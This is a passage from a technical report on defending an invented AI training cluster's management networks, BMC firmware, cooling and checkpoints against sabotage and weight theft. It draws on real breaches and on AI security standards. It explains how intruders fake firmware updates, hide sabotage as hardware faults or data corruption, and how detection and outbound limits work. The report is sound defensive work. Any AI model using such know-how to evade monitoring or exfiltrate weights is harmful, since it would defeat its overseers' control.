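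These percentages are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. The calculation also assumes that all attackers are equally capable. Suppose half of them get through any given layer 19% of the time and the other half only 1%. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average, but both layers fail in 1.8% of attacks rather than 1%, even if they share no components. An attacker who gets through one layer is more likely to be skilled enough to get through the next, so the 1% figure is optimistic even for a well-separated design.

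### The usual shared causes

| Shared cause | What can fail together | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One directory | Logins to jump hosts, management nodes and storage | A directory for cluster administrators, and separate accounts for protected checkpoint copies |
| One jump host | Access to servers, switches and facility equipment | One jump host for each management network |
| One firmware supplier | Every device that runs the same faulty code | Another supplier for the verifier and the outbound limit |
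| One administrator | A system and the defence meant to contain it | Nobody has rights over both |
| One update server | Software on several planes | Separate signing keys, and updates on different days |

The supplier is the hardest to separate. In the invented cluster, NVIDIA makes the GPUs, DPUs, adapters, NVLink switches, InfiniBand switches, UFM and the Infra Controller. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of hardware suppliers leaves buyers with little leverage. An operator can't realistically buy half of its GPUs elsewhere, but it can use another company's equipment for the few devices that have to survive a flaw in NVIDIA's products.

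Hardware from two vendors may still share firmware code, since many vendors build on OpenBMC or AMI's firmware. The operator has to ask each supplier what its firmware contains.

On a small team, defences most often fail together because the same administrator controls them. A cluster with a few dozen administrators may have only two people who understand the storage system, and both may also run the provisioning controller. Splitting the roles could leave nobody available at night. A reasonable compromise is to assign separate administrators only for the outbound limit, the key server and the protected checkpoint copies, because these guard against losses that the operator cannot reverse.

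To look for other shared causes, the operator can list the logins, networks and people that each pair of defences in the table has in common. Eight defences make 28 pairs, which take at most a day to check.

### Mass deletion through a working console

The best-documented recent example of a destructive management-plane breach involved office equipment. The US medical equipment maker Stryker (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 an attacker used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate product for managing company laptops and phones, to wipe its internal systems. The wipe disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers.

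SOCRadar, a security company, cites a report that the attacker wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. It also cites reports that the attacker had taken over one administrator account and used it to create another with the highest level of access. Stryker had not confirmed that the attack worked this way.

If the figure is right, the attacker wiped about 444 devices a minute. At that rate, all 4,032 compute trays in the invented cluster would be wiped in about nine minutes. If wipes were limited to 80 trays in any ten minutes, 98% of the trays would still be intact at that point.

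Separate hosting appears to have limited the damage. Stryker reported in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that products hosted on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and on customers' own servers, kept working. One of these products used Microsoft's login service, which Stryker said the attack had not affected. Separate login systems may therefore have mattered as much as separate clouds.

The separation did not protect the business functions that relied on the damaged network. The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping, and some patients had operations postponed. Twelve days later, Stryker was still restoring systems.

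Most of this evidence comes from Stryker, the victim, and parts of its account changed. Stryker first said it had found no malware, then reported a malicious file that had helped the attacker hide. Boardroom Alpha reproduces a company filing that describes the disruption as "including but not limited to" the Microsoft environment, which is broader than Stryker's first description.

CISA (2026) responded with an alert about device-management systems. AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) lists the alert's recommendations, which include requiring a second administrator to approve high-impact actions. That is good advice, but if the reports about the new account are right, it might not have been enough, because an intruder who can create administrators can also supply the second approval. The right to create accounts therefore has to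 be controlled outside the console.

### Locks that an administrator can remove

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 broke into a large company with several subsidiaries. Multi-factor login and access rules blocked the group's attempts to use several privileged accounts. The group then found an automated account with the highest level of access and no second login factor, and used it to take control of the company's cloud systems.

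| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Worked on the accounts that had it |
| Locks against deletion | The group removed many of them |
| Rules that make stored data unchangeable | The group removed some, while others held |
| Delayed deletion of encryption keys | Allows recovery for 90 days by default |
| Protection against copying | Failed, because the group copied the data before deleting it |

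A lock that the top administrator can remove protects against accidents but not against an intruder with that administrator's account. Delayed deletion worked better because the cloud provider keeps a deleted key for a set period. The protected checkpoint copies in a training cluster should have the same delay, so that even the storage system's administrators have to wait before a deletion becomes permanent.

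The immutable copies did nothing to keep the data secret. This is a serious limitation for a training cluster, because theft of the weights ranks above loss of access to them in the threat model.

### Recovery tools inside the system they restore

Virtualization consoles are another frequent target. Companies use VMware's vSphere to run many virtual machines on shared servers, and its console, vCenter, controls them all. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes how the criminal group UNC3944 persuaded help desks to reset passwords, took over company directories and used them to reach vCenter. From there the group could copy data, delete backups and encrypt every virtual machine, sometimes within hours of its first access.

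Mandiant blames the loss of backups partly on the use of the same administrator accounts to manage both the virtual machines and their backups. It recommends separate credentials for the backup system and backup copies that nobody can delete for a set time. Mandiant sells help with such incidents and describes a general pattern instead of named victims, so its account shows how these attacks work but not how often they succeed.

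It also warns against running the directory and the backup system on the platform they are supposed to protect. Carrera (2026) explains in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* that if an attacker encrypts the platform, the directory goes down with it, and administrators can no longer log in to vCenter to repair anything. They then have to restore virtual machines server by server, which takes far longer.

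A training cluster could easily have the same circular dependency. If the verifier or the Infra Controller's password store runs on machines that the controller manages, one breach could disable both the service and the means of restoring it.

Carrera found a similar circular dependency in vCenter's built-in firewall. The firewall is meant to keep intruders out, but an intruder with the right administrator login can turn it off. He concludes that once those credentials are stolen, the surrounding network is the only layer of defence left, so physical firewalls should enforce the most important rules. His conclusion supports putting permanent rules in the cluster's front-end switches.

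### Server managers and power plants

The closest match to a provisioning controller is HPE OneView, which companies use to set up and manage data-centre hardware. Help Net Security's *Recently fixed HPE OneView flaw is being exploited (CVE-2025-37164)* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed attacks on a OneView flaw that let anyone who could reach the software run code on it without logging in. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-37164* warns that such platforms often have broad privileges and little monitoring because people trust them. It advises operators to assume an intruder is already inside.

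TechRadar's *New botnet targets HPE OneView vulnerability, so patch now* reports that security researchers counted more than 40,000 automated attack attempts. The attempts show that criminals look for this kind of software, but they are not successful intrusions and are little evidence of what a skilled attacker would do with the access.

The nearest comparison for building controls is the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national response team, the attackers aimed only to destroy, and their targets were more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* summarizes CISA's finding that default passwords let them into control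 equipment.

The attackers did less damage than their access suggests. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that they tampered with firmware at substations but did not interrupt electricity or heat, and that their data-wiping program failed at the heating plant. A power station can keep generating after its operators lose remote control, just as a coolant distribution unit (CDU) can keep pumping if it retains its last safe settings.

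In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heating plant in the same campaign. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion from a wind farm to the plant through a private APN, a closed mobile-data network, and describes disruption there. Such a network connects every site that uses it, though operators may think it is safe because it is separate from the internet. Operators of a cluster that relies on one for emergency access or remote cooling equipment should put a firewall between their own devices and the others on the network.

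### How closely these cases resemble a training cluster

The resemblance is strongest when intruders use stolen logins. At Stryker and in the attacks that Microsoft and Mandiant describe, intruders did much of the damage with ordinary management commands, so fixing software flaws would not have been enough. The Infra Controller has equally powerful commands.

Some of these entry routes should be easier to close on a training cluster than on a corporate network. UNC3944 exploited help desks that reset passwords for employees they had never met. A company with a few dozen cluster administrators can require them to appear in person for a reset. It also doesn't need to let thousands of laptops and phones connect to the cluster's management network.

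Separation preserves availability less well on a training cluster than it did at Stryker, whose separately hosted products kept working while its office network was down. A synchronous training job cannot continue on the unaffected half of its racks unless its operator planned for that. Separation still reduces the repair work and protects the weights, but it does much less to keep the job running.

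Repair could also be harder than for wiped laptops, which usually work again after a software reinstall. An intruder with BMC access could leave malicious firmware in thousands of trays, and that firmware would survive a reinstall.

The public record is also selective. Victims rarely announce an intrusion that a well-separated network stopped early, and a state that secretly copied a model would have strong reason to leave the cluster running. These cases are therefore better evidence about sabotage and extortion than about theft, which the invented cluster's owner fears most.

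## Detecting a breach and restoring the cluster

One odd line in a log may be the only sign that someone has copied a model. That line is easier to find on a management network than on an office network, where staff visit new websites and keep irregular hours. In the GB200 version of the invented cluster, 12 management nodes send a few kinds of request to the same 12,096 BMCs, and firmware updates happen in scheduled windows.

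Fixed rules can do most of the detection. Software that wrongly flagged one in a million of the 17.4 million daily sensor readings would raise about 17 false alarms a day, whereas a rule against one baseboard management controller (BMC) contacting another should raise almost none.

### Signals on each plane

| Plane | Signal | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Server BMCs | A BMC opens a connection to anything except its log, time or address server | A factory reset restored the default settings |
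| GPU fabric | A new subnet manager appears | The active manager failed and the standby took over |
| Firmware | A measurement changes outside an update window | A technician fitted a replacement part |
| Provisioning | Someone creates an administrator or wipes a tray without a work order | An engineer was fixing an outage |
| Cooling | An unfamiliar address writes a new temperature target | A vendor's technician connected a laptop |

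The management switches should already drop most connections that a BMC tries to open, so dropped packets have to trigger the alarm. Logging dropped packets can be overwhelming on a busy network, but this network should have very few of them.

Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, list what the company records on its BMCs, including which interface each person used and how firmware was installed. If an operator updates BMCs only through Redfish, an update from the server's own operating system is suspicious even when the version number is right.

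The source address of a command is less useful on the cooling network, because an intruder who takes over the building management system sends commands from a familiar address. The operator should also watch the values being written. A long synchronous training run produces nearly constant heat, so the operator should call the plant room if a cooling target changes partway through.

### Ordinary failures as cover

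Hardware faults are frequent and cause many of the same symptoms as an attack. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures from a very large run, a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of the newer B200 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the older figures for Meta's Llama 3.

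| Cluster | Failures or interruptions | Scaled to 16,128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 4.6 a day, at eight GPUs a server |
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 7.6 a day |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 9.9 a day |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 12.9 a day |

All four rates are well above the one stop a day assumed earlier for rolling firmware updates. At those rates, 20 rack swaps could take two to five days instead of 20 days.

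In Meta's list of causes, 38 of the 678 interruptions were system reboots, and a restart forced by a hostile BMC could easily be put in that category. At ten interruptions a day, the invented cluster would have a system reboot about every two days. Software should compare each one with the log of power commands. Only two of the 678 interruptions came from the cooling system, or about one a month at the same rate, so staff have time to investigate every cooling failure as a possible attack.

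Slow machines are harder to detect than failed ones. Lablup notes that a component that slows down may give no error code, and its operators noticed slow servers only by comparing one training session with another. According to *MCCL* (2026), slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, so an intruder who slowed the network for an hour might attract no attention. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 without a clear fault signal in three months on 9,600 of ByteDance's GPUs. The counts probably cover more machines, because they would otherwise mean a failure every three minutes in a job that spent 97% of its time training. Even so, 13% of the recorded failures gave no clear fault signal.

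Lablup examined 751 measurements around ten GPU failures and found none that gave consistent warning across different types of failure. Ten failures is a small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that hardware readings alone can distinguish sabotage from wear, even with more sensors.

Someone tampering with a model could pass the changes off as silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. A saboteur would presumably make smaller changes, which would be harder to detect.

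Salpekar and colleagues also built a test that could help detect a breach. It runs the same training steps on many servers, with every source of randomness removed, and compares the resulting checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs is faulty or compromised. But the test won't detect tampering in the training code or data, because every server will then produce the same wrong checkpoint.

Automatic recovery can destroy the evidence. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7% and 73% of failures. The second comes from a cluster of only 256 GPUs, but in both cases restarting is a sensible response to many faults. Before restarting a job, the recovery software should save the tray's BMC log, recent power commands and firmware measurements. This takes seconds, and these records may be the only evidence available to a later investigation.

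In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. A tray that keeps failing probably has bad hardware, but someone should still check its firmware before sending it for repair and putting it back.

### A log store outside every plane

An intruder with administrator rights on a plane can usually delete that plane's logs. Copies of the logs should therefore go to a store that none of the monitored systems can alter. The Infra Controller must not provision this store, its BMCs need their own network, and its administrators should have no rights over the equipment whose logs it holds.

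The log store should accept new records and refuse to change or delete old ones for a fixed period. Each record can also contain a hash of the one before it, so that a missing record breaks the chain. The operator can send the latest hash off site, so that a chain rebuilt by an intruder won't match it. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute adds only 46 kilobytes a day to outbound traffic.

The store should timestamp each record using the store's own clock. Otherwise an intruder who shifts the time on one plane could make a shutdown command appear to come after the failure it caused. The store should also raise an alarm when a device stops sending records.

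Log storage is cheap compared with the rest of the cluster. If each of the 17,836 devices in the GB200 version sends 100 bytes of logs a second, a year of logs takes up about 56 terabytes, which is less space than six checkpoints. Keeping two or three years of logs is sensible because firmware implants can go unreported for a long time.

### Why reinstalling the server is not enough

The iLOBleed implant blocked firmware updates on HPE's iLO 4 controllers and falsely reported that they had succeeded. Attackers had been using it since 2020, and the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described it in December 2021. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, it wiped the server's disks, survived a reinstall of the operating system, and could then wipe the disks again.

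The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* adds that the attackers disguised the implant as a module of the controller's own firmware and made a fake update screen. But they overlooked the login page, which still had the design of version 2.30 on an infected controller that reported version 2.55.

As Moore sets out, reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disk does not remove compromised BMC firmware, because it is stored on a separate flash chip. A firmware update is meant to overwrite that chip, but the BMC's existing firmware normally receives the file, writes it and reports the version afterwards. Compromised firmware can discard the file, wait as long as a real update would take and then report the new version number.

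Installing updates promptly might have prevented some of these infections. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's community forum, a customer reports that HPE's support staff said the company had patched the underlying flaw in 2017.

Moore's timeline of BMC attacks, which runs to 2025, lists only one implant, iLOBleed. Implants may be rare, or few owners may look for them. Most later evidence comes from researchers. Ivanov, for example, described altered Supermicro firmware that ran from an early stage of the BMC's start-up. In July 2026, Help Net Security reported a cruder attack that left a ransom note on the login page of an exposed iLO 4 controller. Nobody has confirmed whether the attacker encrypted anything, but they had gained access to the controller and changed its login page.

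After a suspected BMC breach, the operator needs a way to rewrite the BMC's firmware without using the BMC's own software. A separate root-of-trust chip may be able to restore the flash before the BMC starts. Without one, a technician has to attach a programmer, a small device that writes directly to the flash chip.

### The order of restoration

Each step removes something that could undo the next one:

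1. Isolate the cluster. Staff cut the outbound links first, because stolen data cannot be recovered, and then separate the management networks from one another. Cooling continues on its local settings, and administrators use the emergency route.
2. Preserve evidence. They copy the disks and memory of the management nodes and lock the logs against deletion. The trays should stay plugged in for now, because the BMCs run on standby power and lose the contents of their memory without it.
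3. Rebuild the login system. If the old accounts still worked, the intruder could log in to every system that staff rebuilt afterwards. Administrators collect new hardware keys in person, and the operator replaces its certificate authorities.
4. Rebuild the controllers, including the Infra Controller, the fabric manager and the verifier, with new passwords and keys.
5. Rewrite the BMC firmware through a trusted path, then set new passwords. A hostile BMC could otherwise tamper with a freshly installed server.
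6. Reinstall the servers and DPUs, and check their measurements.
7. Load a checkpoint whose integrity somebody has checked.

The machines for steps 3 and 4 have BMCs too, so strictly speaking the order is circular. The simplest solution is to keep a few disconnected servers with verified firmware in a locked room and rebuild the login system and controllers on those.

A compromised BMC could return a clean copy of its firmware if asked for one, so the programmer or root of trust should instead save the old contents as evidence immediately before overwriting them. Ivanov gives a limit of 64 megabytes for a Supermicro firmware image. At that size, copies from all 12,096 BMCs would fill about 774 gigabytes, so all of them can be kept.

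A separate team can restore the building management system at the same time. The racks should not return to full load until that team has checked the coolant distribution units.

### How long the repair takes

Rewriting the BMC firmware is likely to take the longest if technicians do it by hand. The invented cluster has 4,032 compute trays and 2,016 NVLink switch trays, or 6,048 in all. At 15 minutes a tray:

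6,048 × 0.25 hours = 1,512 technician-hours

The job takes 63 hours with 24 technicians working around the clock, which requires 72 people in three shifts. If the company has only 24 technicians, eight work at a time and the job takes 189 hours, or almost eight days.

Fifteen minutes may also be too low an estimate, since a GB200 compute tray has three BMCs. If each compute tray took half an hour, the total would rise to 2,520 technician-hours, or 105 hours with 24 technicians working at all times.

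Now suppose every tray has a root of trust that can restore its BMCs from a protected copy in 20 minutes. If the operator keeps to the earlier limit of 80 compute trays every ten minutes and restores 40 switch trays alongside them, the last tray is ready after 8 hours 40 minutes. If 2% of the trays fail to recover, 24 technicians need about another hour and a half to restore those 121 trays.

| Method | Time | Cost of idle GPUs at $3 an hour |
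|---|---|---|
| By hand, eight technicians at a time | 189 hours | $9.1 million |
| By hand, 24 at a time | 63 hours | $3.0 million |
| Automatic, 2% repaired by hand | About 10 hours | $0.5 million |
| Automatic, 20% repaired by hand | About 21 hours | $1.0 million |

The difference justifies asking about automatic recovery before buying the racks. However, the protected copy may be an old version that contains the flaw the intruder used, in which case recovery restores that flaw too. The operator has to be able to replace that copy without trusting the BMC, and should rehearse the replacement. Some smaller parts, such as voltage regulators, may have no protected copy. If the intruder could have altered those parts, the operator must either replace them or accept the risk.

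Training can restart before every tray is clean if the job can run on fewer racks. Working by hand, 24 technicians would clean 56 racks, a quarter of the cluster, in about 16 hours. Those racks must have no management connection to the others, or a tray that is still infected could reinfect them.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A hash can show that a checkpoint has not changed since the job saved it. The job should send the hash to the protected log store when it saves the checkpoint, because an intruder who controls the checkpoint storage could replace both a file and a hash kept beside it. Reading a 10-terabyte checkpoint to check it takes a little over a minute at about 150 gigabytes a second, the average speed of Lablup's storage when jobs restarted.

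A checkpoint's hash can't reveal tampering with the training that happened before the job saved the checkpoint. In that case, the safe choice is to restore a checkpoint from before the intruder's first known access, and each day of training discarded costs about $1.2 million in GPU time. Dating the intrusion a few days more precisely could save enough GPU time to cover the cost of a large investigation.

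An operator reluctant to go back that far could rerun a few of the intervals between saved checkpoints on clean servers and compare the results with the saved ones. An exact comparison works only if the original run was deterministic, which usually makes training slower. Sampling can also miss a saboteur who altered only a few intervals. If 1% were altered, checking ten at random would find an altered one only about 10% of the time.

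### Who may stop a training run

The team training the model loses time whenever a run stops, and the security team gets the blame if it fails to stop a theft. Neither is an ideal judge of when to stop a run, so the company should agree on the rules before the run begins. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) recommends giving BMC security a clear owner so that the infrastructure and security teams don't each leave it to the other. The same person could be responsible for the rules on stopping a run.

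Stopping the hypothetical cluster for two hours costs about $97,000. If losing the model would cost a hypothetical $100 million, a stop is worthwhile whenever it has more than about a 0.1% chance of preventing the theft. Applied literally, this rule would justify stopping for almost any alarm. With around ten hardware failures a day, a cautious security officer who followed it might never let the cluster train.

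Cutting the outbound links is a better first response to a suspected theft than stopping the training run. It gives staff time to investigate, and training can usually continue without the links. The case for stopping the run is strongest when an intruder may be changing the model, altering firmware or endangering the equipment.

| Evidence | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One weak sign, such as an unexplained restart | Engineer on duty | Save the evidence and remove the tray at the next checkpoint |
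| One sign with no innocent explanation, such as a subnet manager on an unlisted adapter | Security officer on duty | Cut outbound links and block management changes |
| Signs on two planes, or any confirmed intrusion into the provisioning controller or key server | Security officer on duty, alone | Save a checkpoint and stop the run |
| Danger to people or equipment | Anyone on site | Stop the affected equipment at once |

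The officer needs the authority to stop the run at any hour without first calling an executive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would also work for the second row, where it would make an unresolved alarm stop the run by default.

Requiring signs of a breach on two planes before stopping a run also guards against sabotage through false alarms. An intruder who controls one plane can fake its alarms, and could easily disrupt a run by forcing repeated stops. Evidence from a second plane, with its own administrators and logs, is much harder to fake.

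Restarting the cluster should require more agreement than stopping it, because a mistaken stop wastes a few hours of GPU time, while restarting with one infected management node could mean repeating the whole restoration. The heads of security and training should both sign off on the restart, with a written list of what staff have rebuilt and what they have only assumed to be clean.

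## Testing the defences and judging them against standards

A reviewer can check whether the defences work by comparing the cluster with a published standard, or by attacking it under controlled conditions and recording what happens. A signed list of what staff have rebuilt does not show this. Attacks give better evidence than a comparison with a standard, but standards help the reviewer choose what to test, and customers and governments are likely to ask about the standards.

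### Five documents for a reviewer

Most of the relevant documents start from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls (requirements for a system and the people who run it). NIST sorts many of the controls into low, moderate and high baselines by how much harm a breach could do. An overlay adapts these controls to one kind of system.

Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) wrote SP 800-234, an overlay for supercomputers that tailors 60 controls with performance in mind. Guo and Tomlinson's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, analyses threats and makes basic recommendations but has no controls yet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that an operator could put in place within six to 12 months. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues has 43 controls. TS 104 033, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, bans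 remote access to root accounts and calls for platforms to support the recovery of training after an attack, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

| Document | Status | Written for | Main gap for a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-234 | Final, May 2026 | Supercomputers | Starts from the moderate baseline |
| SP 800-239 | Draft, July 2026 | Computing equipment in AI data centres | No controls yet, and no power or cooling |
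| RAND's SL3 standard | Published August 2026 | Keeping weights from criminals and insiders | Does not aim to stop states or sabotage |
| SL5 Standard | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Laboratories facing the most capable states | Covers only measures that need long preparation |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published June 2026 | AI platforms in data centres and smaller sites | Defines a platform without power or cooling |

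The two drafts differ in what they offer for each management plane.

| Plane | SP 800-239 | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Server BMCs | Describes leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces and attacks that move from the BMC to the server | Does not mention BMCs, but requires GPUs to keep their memory closed to a compromised server |
| GPU fabric | Warns about congestion and about interception between sites | Requires encryption between GPUs, but does not mention subnet managers |
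| Provisioning and scheduling | Recommends human approval for critical actions | Allows only tested, signed code near the weights, and requires two people for critical operations on them |
| Power and cooling | Leaves them to separate work | Lists the isolation of shared power and cooling as an open question |

The gaps in the SL5 Standard are partly deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add most of the remaining controls from existing US government baselines, so a cluster that meets only version 0.1 falls far short of SL5. The SP 800-53 controls that RAND and NIST adapted apply to systems in general, so an operator might apply a control on administrator logins to its servers but forget the fabric manager. To catch such omissions, a reviewer should go through the controls once for each plane.

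NIST does not seem to have published a document on power and cooling in AI data centres yet. Its July workshop included a session on the subject (NIST, 2026), so work is under way. Until NIST publishes one, the best substitutes are SP 800-82, its general guide to industrial controls, and the IEC 62443 standards.

Comments on SP 800-239 were due by 25 September 2026, according to the draft's status page. NIST published the final supercomputer overlay nine months after its comment period ended, going by the dates in NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. At the same pace, the final SP 800-239 would appear in late June 2027.

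### What the law requires

None of the five documents binds a private company by itself, but a contract can require a company to follow them. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that US federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53, and expects SP 800-239 to influence procurement in the same way. The firm has a commercial interest in that prediction because it sells advice on dealing with NIST, but the SP 800-53 requirement is a real precedent.

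Legal duties are broader and vaguer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If each GPU in the invented cluster performed 10^15 calculations a second, the cluster would pass that figure in about a week. The EU's NIS2 directive also covers companies that sell data-centre services, but a company that runs a data centre only for itself may fall outside that category.

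In the US, California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. No federal law seems to set security requirements for private training clusters in general. A UK bill introduced in November 2025 extends existing network-security rules to data centres, including those above 10 megawatts that a company runs for itself. Operators there should check which parts are in force.

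None of these laws specifies how to configure a BMC or a subnet manager, so a company could formally comply with them and still fail most of the tests below.

At NIST's workshop, a speaker from the University of Bristol described voluntarily adopting the UK National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework to review a large AI supercomputer.

### Where general standards assume an office network

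The Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of a training cluster with widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2, SP 800-53 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. It considers many of their controls essential but finds fault with their assumptions about the network and the data.

**Inspection points.** The standards call for traffic to cross a boundary where a firewall can check it. An auditor could approve the hypothetical cluster's outer firewall without asking about the fabric. The operator should have to show which controls take the place of a firewall within the fabric, such as partitions and limits on who can change them.

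General standards treat backups mainly as protection against loss, so an auditor may approve of keeping many copies in many places. In a training cluster, however, every extra checkpoint is another complete model that an attacker could steal. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

There is no common vocabulary for the theft of weights, tampering with a checkpoint or sabotage of a training run. Staff with only a general plan for "data breaches" would have to improvise, and the foundation recommends a separate plan for each type of incident.

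Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Standards for unclassified data centres rarely require enough protection against this.

The foundation proposes starting from the high baseline and documenting where the fabric and management networks need different controls. Guo and colleagues started from the moderate baseline, which NIST intends for systems whose loss would be serious but not catastrophic. That may suit a university supercomputer, but the high baseline is the better choice for a company that expects state attackers. The company can still use the supercomputer overlay to identify controls that could slow the machine down.

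### Objections to the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard requires systems that handle model weights to sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware must restrict how fast data can leave an enclave. These rules would change how a laboratory works, and some objections to them are strong.

An enclave has to fit in one building and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Data that exceeds the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A company that trained across two sites joined by an encrypted high-speed link would fail this requirement, even if the link were well protected.

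Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day. An ordinary synchronous job with a ten-second step exchanges gradients 8,640 times a day, so couriers could not replace its network link. The draft calls for evidence on whether several encryptors in a row could make a network link between sites safe, and says this evidence may change the requirements.

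**Research is slower** because all code must be tested and signed before it runs inside an enclave, so researchers are not allowed to write and run code there interactively. If testing and signing took four hours, a researcher could try only two successive ideas in a working day. The draft proposes running experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments that accept unreviewed code. This helps with much of the work on new methods, but not with studying a model's internal workings, which requires access to the weights.

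The draft gives no total cost. It requires shielded racks for systems that process the weights. At an assumed $50,000 each, 224 racks would cost $11.2 million, about the same as ten days of idle GPUs. Delay is probably a more serious problem than the expense. Some of the required hardware is not yet on sale. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the CPU, whereas the draft requires the GPU to control the isolation.

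The main reply is that a company doesn't have to work this way yet. The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years, so the draft covers those first. This is a good reason to build a shielded room early, but a laboratory in a close race may keep postponing the switch. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that unless something changes, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems automate AI research.

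The outbound limit works only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave. To reduce output, the draft suggests sending summaries instead of full results and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It tells each company to set its own limit based on the model's size, which should mean the compressed size.

The company's own security chief certifies that the building meets the SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues list this self-certification as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Until the first question is settled, "SL5-certified" could mean little more than that a company believes it has met the standard.

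For the invented cluster, RAND's SL3 controls are a more realistic first target than SL5. But SL3 would not be enough against the OC4 attackers its owner plans for, so the tests below also cover state-level threats such as altered firmware.

### Ten acceptance tests

SP 800-53 asks organizations to test for data theft but lets each one decide how often, so a reviewer has to check the frequency the operator chose. The SL5 Standard is more specific about acceptance tests, which equipment has to pass before its owner relies on it. It asks buyers to test a sample of GPUs and confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the GPU rejects unsigned firmware.

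These ten tests use the limits chosen for the invented cluster. The time limits and alarm levels are judgements.

| | Test | Pass condition | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From one BMC's port, try to reach other BMCs in the same rack and in another | No reply, and an alarm within a minute | Live cluster |
| 2 | Start an unauthorized subnet manager on a server's adapter | Routes and keys stay the same, and an alarm names the port | Test rack |
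| 3 | Cut off the corporate directory and log in through the emergency route | Two administrators reach a BMC and a switch within 15 minutes, without DNS | Live cluster |
| 4 | Disconnect the building management system for an hour | Every CDU keeps its coolant within safe limits | Live cluster, during a planned stop |
| 5 | Offer a BMC, a DPU and a GPU altered firmware, then an old version with a known flaw | Each device rejects both | Test rack |
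| 6 | Order the wiping of 81 trays within ten minutes, using two accounts | The gateway blocks the last one and raises an alarm | Simulator |
| 7 | Send 2 gigabytes of random data out through all outbound links at once | Total speed stays at or below 1 megabit a second, and an alarm sounds before 1.1 gigabytes have left | Live cluster |
| 8 | Use a storage administrator's account to delete a protected dummy checkpoint | The file is still readable | Live cluster |
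| 9 | Unplug a rack's network cables and stop its coolant | The rack cuts its own power before any chip exceeds its limit | Test rack |
| 10 | Write harmless altered firmware to a tray's BMC, then restore it | Within 20 minutes, a direct reading of the flash chip matches the approved version | Test rack |

In test 7, 1.1 gigabytes is about a tenth of what can leave in a day at the permitted speed, so a correctly working alarm sounds within about two and a half hours. That is slow, but by then the operator would have lost less than 1% of even the 125-gigabyte compressed model.

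Several of these tests would also pass if a cable were loose, because a BMC whose port has no working connection cannot reach another BMC. Each test therefore needs a control, an action that should succeed. In test 1, the port should first reach its management node. In test 8, the account should be able to delete an unprotected file.

Testers should also avoid warning the staff on duty about tests that depend on an alarm. But the security officer has to know about them, so that nobody stops a training run because of a drill.

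### Live cluster or test rack

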